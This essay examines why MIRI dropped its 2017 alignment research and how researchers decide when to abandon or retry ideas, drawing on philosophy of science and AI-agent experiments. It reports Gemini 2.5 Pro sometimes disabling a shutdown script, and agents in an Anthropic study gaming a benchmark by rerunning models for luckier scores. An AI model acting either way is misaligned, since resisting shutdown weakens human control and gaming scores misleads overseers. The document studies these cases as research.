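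The statement expresses only weak doubt about the approach. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor implementation by MIRI, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory. This is Duhem's problem, except that no prediction had failed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought that correcting mistakes in how they had approached the research might save it.

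Yudkowsky and Soares have not given up the premise behind the work either. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they call the present way of building AI a dead end for alignment, but they see no reason in principle why people could not build an aligned superintelligence with a much better understanding and different formal tools. They have become more pessimistic about who could do it. By 2024, both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence and should first look for ways to enhance human cognition.

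MIRI explained its doubts about progress more clearly. It had achieved less than it hoped, and its leaders had seen the details. But it did not publish the milestones it had missed, so outsiders cannot judge how far short it fell.

The third doubt was whether enough time remained. Soares wrote that alignment research has a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He argued that if a project is moving too slowly to meet that deadline, researchers are better off looking for another one. Trying to rescue the project would also delay that search. This reason for stopping could apply even if the theory were true.

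### The move to policy and communication

MIRI had no better plan ready in 2020 and spent the next two years looking for one, while supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better.

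MIRI made the decision because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had responded to warnings about AI better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and US senators were asking experts for their estimates of the probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but it rated every other plan it knew of as worse. Most of its researchers forecast the arrival of AGI in a poll in autumn 2023. The median forecast was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one person at 52. The poll came three years after MIRI stopped prioritizing the 2017 directions, so it helps explain this later decision more than the decision to deprioritize them.

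Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart agreed with a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer run was research, especially technical work that could support safety standards.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. Its work was separate from the 2017 directions, and much of it was public. In the newsletter announcing the departure, MIRI praised the team but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) made the same point about the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI has kept to the new strategy. Its June update, *Announcing* (2026), lists media appearances and six new papers by its technical governance team.

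### What outsiders can learn from the failure

Other researchers can learn very little about the theory from MIRI's decision to drop its 2017 research directions. They could find the errors in published defences against adversarial inputs because they had the code, and they could argue about sparse autoencoders because they had the test results. For the 2017 directions, they have only a few paragraphs of description and the leaders' verdict. They cannot check whether an algorithm failed, whether the team tried the most promising version, or whether it was ever tested.

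The outcome shows that a capable and well-funded group did not get the results it wanted in about three years. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but those figures cover the whole organisation. Without knowing how many people worked on each idea, an outsider can't tell whether this was a serious attempt at one approach or a brief look at several.

When MIRI (2025) asked for donations, one reader suggested that it could report on secret projects without revealing anything dangerous by giving each project's type, the hours spent on it and whether it was still going. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, replied that in his personal view one ambitious research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien dated it to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be the work that began in 2017. Sabien found it hard to draw lessons from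 past projects beyond general ones, for example that a project needs an owner with a clear vision and that smaller, clearer projects succeed more often.

The secrecy may also have contributed to the failure. Abram Demski, a member of the Agent Foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. Demski's impression was that this slows the work significantly, the opposite of what Soares had predicted. Demski also never knew exactly what was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something good enough. Nobody ran the same project in public for comparison, but if Demski is right, part of the slow progress came from how MIRI organised the work and is not evidence against the theory.

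### Theory that others continued

Outsiders could not take over the 2017 directions because they had no access to them, but several continued the published work on agent foundations.

Demski still works on "tiling agents", the question of when an AI system that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties that matter for safety. Such a system cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. People face the same difficulty with AI, which is one of Demski's reasons for continuing. In 2018, Soares reported having stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working on the new directions, and said that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

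Other researchers have built on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 0 or 1, and then outputs the other number. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program outputs each number half the time.

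Reflective oracles help with a problem about agents that learn from one another. A Bayesian agent learns reliably if the true state of affairs is among the possibilities it considers. But it is hard to define a set of possibilities that includes other agents that are just as complex and are also modelling it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such a set for agents that are part of their own environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a related use of the oracles excellent and perhaps underappreciated. One reason is that a program can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, though it can't determine when it has reached the right answer.

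Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed another line of theory, infra-Bayesianism, for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. ALTER (2024), a research group in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel as MIRI moved away from mathematics. *Theory*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, lists ten papers on agent foundations, four on tiling agents and six on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. The work therefore continued after MIRI's departure, but the number of papers doesn't show whether it is getting closer to making an AI system safe. The results on reflective oracles are still about idealised agents.

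### Arguments over the decision

Some critics think MIRI concluded too much from slow progress. One commenter on the 2024 announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about space, and then Einstein made rapid progress without it. On this view, a few years without a breakthrough are weak evidence about the next few. Another commenter had thought since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now thought it was overconfident about how hard the problem is.

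*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticises MIRI from the other side, arguing that its plan of about 2013, to build a world-changing safe AI itself, was bad even given what people knew then. If so, MIRI did not need years of slow research to find that out. The argument is about that overall plan, not the quality of the 2017 theory.

Defenders of the change mostly accept the argument about time. One wrote that if researchers cannot speed up alignment work, MIRI (2024) was right to try to slow down AI capabilities work.

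### How a deadline changes the choice

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a team could reasonably abandon an approach it still believes in. Suppose it is 60% sure that a slow approach is sound and, if so, expects success to take 30 years on average. It is only 20% sure of a second approach, but that one would take five years on average. If a sound approach has the same chance of succeeding in each year that remains, the chance of success before a deadline is

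probability that the approach is sound × (1 − e^(−years left / average years needed))

| Years until the deadline | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38% | 20% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 9% | 13% |

The team should choose the slow approach if it has 30 years left but switch if it has only five, even though it has learned nothing new about either theory.

Under the same assumptions, three years without success on a slow approach would lower the team's confidence that the approach is sound only from 60% to about 58%. If the team had expected success to take five years on average, its confidence would fall to about 45%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how soon the researchers expected results, which MIRI did not publish.

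A deadline is a less convincing reason to stop if the forecast behind it is shaky or if there is nothing faster to switch to. MIRI had no faster alternative in 2020, so it was betting that it would find one. It later turned to policy work, and an international halt would move the deadline back, making slow research more valuable. When the Agent Foundations team left, one reader asked why MIRI would not keep sponsoring research on problems that people would need the extra time to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still funded some alignment research and was glad the team's work existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves.

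Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, partly because they thought this kind of theory should be ready if AI systems become able to help with the research. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that its members would be better off on their own, raising their own money and not depending on an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

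## How researchers decide when to stop, and when to try again

MIRI stopped because its work was going too slowly, without knowing whether the theory was wrong. Other teams face a smaller version of this choice whenever a project stalls. Several researchers have published rules for deciding when to stop, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether any general rule can be right. The decision also depends on how much effort another attempt would take, which AI agents have recently reduced for some kinds of alignment research.

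### Testing the riskiest step first

Suppose a project has two steps and succeeds only if both do. One takes two weeks and has a 50% chance of failing. The other takes eight weeks and has a 20% chance of failing. A team that starts with the short step goes on to the long one only half the time, so its expected cost is

2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 weeks

If it starts with the long step, the expected cost is

8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 weeks

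The project has a 40% chance of success either way. The order only affects how much time the team loses if the project fails.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2018) recommends, as a general rule, starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. Here, that is the step with 25 percentage points a week rather than 2.5. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first and then often hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work useless.

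An even better approach is to look for evidence that takes little effort to get about every step before finishing any of them. Before preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some. If one component is hard to build, the researcher can substitute a stand-in, such as one that looks up the answers in the test set. If the system does badly even with a perfect component, there is no point in building a real one.

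When something fails, Steinhardt asks why, to avoid trying other versions that would fail for the same reason. A method with three interdependent steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 versions. One failed experiment rules out only one of them, but an argument that a whole approach cannot work may rule out hundreds. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that all shared one flaw, although the data from the first couple of weeks were enough to reveal it.

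Steinhardt treats discouragement as a reason to try to prove that an approach is doomed, not as proof that it is. If the attempt fails, he often becomes more optimistic. This is a demanding standard for abandoning an idea, but a researcher can still put the idea aside because something else looks better.

The evidence for this advice is mostly personal experience. Steinhardt went from making little progress in more than a year to finishing a project every four months, but says other changes contributed. The arithmetic also assumes that each step ends in a clear success or failure. In practice, a step can drag on with no obvious moment to stop, while each unsuccessful week slightly lowers its odds of success.

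### Time limits and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives itself two weeks to find out whether a new direction shows promise, and drops the direction if it doesn't. During that time, researchers can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would test what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the time limit once. The team suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

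The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. They stopped there, without using more demanding methods for studying the model's internals.

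These rules could reward better scores at the expense of understanding. Studying a network's internals usually takes more work than changing a prompt. If every such project has to beat prompting on a proxy task within a few weeks, a team may drop one while still learning something important from it. Over time, teams might keep only the projects that improved a score.

The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether others can discover it, or use their explanation of a behaviour to predict an experiment's result. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team also warns against trusting proxy tasks too much. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect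 score on a poor benchmark and miss real deception.

This reply is convincing for researchers who already have an explanation to test, but less helpful at the start, when they may not know what they are looking for. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a precise goal, and devised objective tests only after they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. According to the DeepMind team, the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for proxy tasks.

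According to DeepMind, Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has early access to new models, where there is more to discover, and unusually good research taste. The two-week limit is a rule of thumb from one team's experience, and that team says the right length depends on how long experiments take.

### Whether research taste predicts success

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. It is hard to measure because people rarely carry out the projects they reject, so a researcher who turns down a good idea may never find out. A proper test would mean recording forecasts for many projects and then running all of them, including those that seemed unpromising.

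AI agents have made a partial test practical. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the faults.

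They then compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

This doesn't show that the researchers had poor taste. All the agents had read the same literature, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair try. A good starting point matters less to an agent team that can test about 150 methods than to a person who has time for three. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. On three of the seven faults they covered, none of their ideas improved every benchmark while also passing a check on the model's general abilities. This is better evidence that first attempts often fail, even when an experienced person designs them, than that the researchers had poor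 taste.

A second experiment also suggests that choosing ideas may matter less than testing them well. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 attempts by agents based on 18 models to make a small language model train in fewer steps. Nearly all the agents found the same winning ideas, and the best differed from the rest mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments. But some of that skill was a narrower kind of taste, such as recognising when a small simulation would be more informative than another training run.

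Both experiments had quick, objective scores, which make it easy to correct a bad choice. Taste is probably more valuable when feedback takes years, but it is also hardest to check then. Confidence is not enough to establish good taste, as the DeepMind team's mistaken prediction about sparse autoencoders showed. The evidence for exploration in general is better than the evidence for any individual's judgment. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, estimates that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations without exploring.

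### Hard problems and tractable ones

A field can end up working on the wrong problems even if every researcher stops for a good reason. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this has happened. He compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly realises that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but the field now has one fewer person working on the harder problem.

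A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem, where 10% get a visible result each year, and 50 start on an easy one, where 80% do. If everyone without a result leaves at the end of each year, after two years there will be 32 people on the easy problem and probably nobody on the hard one. The numbers would be the same whichever problem mattered more.

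Wentworth thinks there is also a psychological cause. Some people glimpse the hard part of a problem, see nowhere to start, and turn to an easier version that they later justify as useful. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he thinks are more likely to find somewhere to start, and having them work mostly apart from the existing field.

Critics answered that nobody has proved that debate or eliciting latent knowledge cannot work, so giving up on them because of theoretical objections could be another way of avoiding a hard problem. On this view, imperfect methods belong in a portfolio, because several partial safeguards might together make an early AI system safe enough to help with the remaining research. In a later review below *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is people sensibly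 prioritising problems they can solve.

The essay explains how a field could drift towards easy problems but mostly assumes that alignment research has. The DeepMind team's work on reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders fits that claim well. Debate fits it less well, because some of its inventors went on to work directly on the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The portfolio argument also has a weakness: people can use it to justify keeping any method that does a little good. Its proponents need to say what each method adds to the others and what result would lead them to drop it. A portfolio could also include a few people working on problems where visible progress is unlikely, with funders judging them by whether they understand the difficulty better than before. By that standard, Alice's months would count as useful work.

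### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when scientists are right to persist after a failed prediction. He assessed research programmes, each a series of theories that share a few central claims, which he called the hard core. The theories also rely on assumptions that scientists may change, such as how many planets there are or how accurate a telescope is. If a prediction fails, scientists normally keep the core and change one of these assumptions, which Duhem had shown that logic allows.

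Lakatos judged a research programme by what its revised versions predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Newton's theory let Halley calculate when and where a comet would return, and it appeared as predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing, so that its supporters are only explaining away bad results.

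This test can help judge excuses in alignment research. Researchers claimed that sparse autoencoders are better at discovery than at detection only after the autoencoders had performed worse than simpler probes. By Lakatos's standard, the claim is still a legitimate new version of the idea because it led to a prediction that other people could test. Results so far are mixed, so the programme is neither clearly progressive nor clearly degenerating.

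Lakatos did not say how long a research programme has to degenerate before scientists should leave it, and he accepted that degenerating programmes can recover. One that recovered was the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach argued, with Lakatos's help, that this programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary explanation. It recovered after James Flynn reported in 1987 that IQ scores differed greatly between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

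Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists and funders must abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes kill one that would have recovered, but if they don't have to, the label makes no practical difference. Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not advice on whether to continue them. Scientists could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. Funders still have to decide how much money to spend, and an honest appraisal doesn't settle that.

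### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best one available, from pursuing it, which means spending time working on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, he held that scientists should accept the line of research that has solved the most problems but pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. A new idea may therefore be worth working on even if nobody should believe it yet. The encyclopedia's later entry, *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, reports that nearly everyone now recognises some such distinction, though not necessarily Laudan's way of measuring success.

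Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria gave doctors in 1954 a reason not to accept that bacteria caused ulcers, but not necessarily a reason for everyone to stop looking. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, stopped pursuing a theory that some of them still thought might be right.

Laudan's criterion is difficult to apply because people can count problems in different ways. The movements of the planets might be one problem or eight. Research on sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have seemed to progress rapidly to someone who counted each improvement in reconstruction as a solved problem, but very little to someone who counted only useful tasks. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Von Eckardt (1990) also criticised the idea that a faster rate of progress makes a line of research rational to pursue, using cognitive science as the test case.

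Other philosophers have proposed different standards. *Rationally warranted promise* lists some of them, including whether an idea keeps suggesting new experiments and whether it could eventually form a coherent whole. *What Should We Do in Science?* argues that past success is only one possible criterion, because scientists should choose their next project for its promise. It adds that science is more robust if alternatives are available when the leading theory runs into problems. That is a reason for a community to keep pursuing some unpopular directions, but not for any particular person to work on them.

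### Dividing the work

In a 1990 article on the division of cognitive labour, Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its scientists between two approaches when one looks more promising. If each additional scientist adds less to an approach's chance of success than the one before, some scientists would be more useful on the less promising approach.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), and the two outcomes are independent.

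| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 63% |
| 7 | 3 | 64% |
| 6 | 4 | 64% |

The best split is seven and three, which does slightly better than six and four. If all ten join the approach most likely to succeed, the community does worse, even though each of them has made a reasonable choice.

Kitcher made the surprising point that researchers' ambition can help a field succeed. If everyone on a successful approach shares the credit equally, each of ten people on A can expect 0.058 units of credit, but one who moved alone to B could expect 0.09. People move until two are on B, because a third would expect less credit there than on A. Selfish researchers therefore reach a 63% chance of success, close to the best possible.

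In a 2003 article, Michael Strevens examined science's custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The custom discourages people from joining an approach that would probably finish second. Strevens argued that this is often good for society, because making the same discovery a second time adds little.

That argument applies less well to AI safety. A second way to detect deception could be very valuable if it fails in different cases from the first. Credit also tends to go to new methods, so a researcher may gain little by rerunning someone else's failed experiment, even if the field would learn a lot. Funders can correct for this by paying for replications and work on less popular approaches.

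### Agreeing too soon

Kevin Zollman studied how a community can abandon a good idea by sharing results too efficiently. His 2010 article on the benefits of temporary disagreement uses Palmer's ulcer study as an example. In his model, scientists choose between an established method and a new one. They use whichever looks better, based on their own results and those their colleagues share with them. If the new method happens to produce poor results by chance, everyone who hears about them may stop using it, and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake.

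Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Three teams each try the new method ten times, and a team gives up if it sees fewer than five successes. Each team has a 26% chance of giving up, so if each looks only at its own results, the chance that all three give up is about 2%. If they pool their 30 trials and all give up when there are fewer than 15 successes, that chance is about 23%. Pooling makes any one team slightly less likely to abandon the better method, but it makes all three much more likely to abandon it at once.

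In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections between scientists reached agreement more slowly but chose the better method more often. Stubborn scientists had a similar effect because they kept testing an idea after early failures. Combining few connections with stubbornness was harmful because the group then took too long to agree.

Later researchers found that the advantage of sparse communication depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that it appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and two methods that are almost equally good. Frey and Šešelja changed other assumptions, for example by making scientists slower to abandon a theory, and found that the advantage was not robust. In a model by Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer, where scientists exchange arguments as well as results, more communication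 was generally better.

Some alignment research may resemble the hard case, with a handful of teams looking for small differences on two or three AI models, but the models of research communities do not justify keeping results secret. Demski thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's work, and a team can't know to avoid a bug it never hears about. A community can get most of the benefit of secrecy by publishing everything and funding at least one team to continue after the others have moved on.

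### The price of another attempt

Researchers have traditionally had to be selective about which failed experiments they repeat, because each one might take a person weeks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, by a further 1% takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

AI agents are much cheaper by the hour than human researchers. An agent in the Anthropic study cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each of which trained for about half an hour on one processor. Even the best had to work on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the leading method did better there than the untrained model on all ten faults. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in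 two weeks.

A retest is worth running if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. Suppose a revived idea would be worth $50,000, and retesting it takes 40 hours of work by a person or an agent at the hourly rates above. The computing costs in the table are also assumptions.

| Who runs the test | Computing cost | Total cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
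| Person | $200 | $6,200 | 12% |
| AI agent | $200 | $360 | 0.7% |
| Person | $20,000 | $26,000 | 52% |
| AI agent | $20,000 | $20,160 | 40% |

When experiments are small, cheap labour makes it worthwhile to retest ideas that almost certainly won't work. Cheaper labour changes the decision much less for large experiments, because most of their cost is computing.

### A good idea lost to a bug

Quick tests are useful only if the agent runs them correctly. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on AI research agents, cites a case from Prime Intellect's August 2026 study of training speed. The model Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalisation, a promising technique that rescales the rows of a table of numbers to a common size. Prime Intellect says the model "lost row normalization twice because of its own scaling bugs", and gives this as one example of how weaker models take their own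 errors as proof that an idea is bad. Prime Intellect does not say how much Grok 4.5 would have gained by fixing the bugs.

Another agent handled a similar failure better. Kimi K3 tried a training algorithm called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the standard method. It reproduced the problem on a tiny artificial task, found that the algorithm was moving almost at right angles to the correct direction, and fixed the code. The loss fell to 3.57, which was still worse than the standard method, so Kimi K3 rejected SOAP with much better reason than the original result had given it.

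The strongest agents also retried ideas that had failed when the rest of the training procedure had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by adjusting a setting called β2, a change that had not helped earlier. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone and found some pairs that helped. These agents treated a negative result as applying only to the procedure they had used in that test. They also removed old improvements that no longer helped.

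An automated retest needs a positive control, a result known to work that the agent should be able to reproduce. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether leading models of the time could reproduce improvements to NanoGPT that people had already shown to work. The models struggled even with detailed hints. Agents are now far more capable, but the same check is still useful. If an agent can't reproduce a known success, its failure to revive a doubtful idea is weak evidence against that idea.

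Testing that takes little effort also produces false successes. Suppose researchers retest 1,000 old ideas, of which ten are good, using a test that detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. About eight good ideas and 50 bad ones will pass. An independent second test with the same error rates would leave about six good ideas and two or three bad ones. Prime Intellect required each claimed record to pass a test with eight training runs, so a false claim had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

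Chen and colleagues saw agents try to exploit this kind of luck. Of the 39 attempts they classed as cheating, 26 were reruns of the same model in the hope of a better score, and one of those reached the top three on its leaderboard. Their check for damage to general abilities was also weak. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five, but the test was too imprecise to reject a model unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Someone who saw only that the models had passed might think the methods had done no harm.

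### Shelving instead of abandoning

If trying again will soon take little effort, a team has less reason to decide now whether to abandon an idea for good. It can shelve the idea by stopping work and stating what change would justify another attempt. *The Life of a Negative Result* recommends recording the conditions of each failure and rerunning the test when those conditions change. The record should include the code, the suspected cause and a small test that would quickly show whether anything is different.

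The DeepMind team's condition for returning to sparse autoencoders is too vague to be much use. For the failed attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate, a more useful condition for trying again would be that a model can reliably judge a subclaim when given the relevant text. Researchers could check that in an afternoon, before starting any debate training.

Shelving a research direction to retry later is most useful when researchers suspect it failed for lack of tools or scale, and can name the missing tool or ability. If a proof rules out a method, retrying makes sense only if one of the proof's assumptions changes. Better models will not fix a defence that only hides adversarial examples from one kind of search, so rerunning it would be a waste even if a cheap agent did the work.

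Retests by agents also help much more with some problems than others. Chen and colleagues' agents could work on deception and flattery because benchmarks already existed. They would have had no target for a fault that nobody can measure, and faults that appear only after days of autonomous work would need much longer tests. If researchers retest only what agents can score, they will give measurable problems still more attention and worsen the drift that Wentworth describes. When today's models offer only very poor proxy tasks, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting for more capable models. A team that follows this advice should write down which ability it is waiting for, so that someone notices when a model has it.
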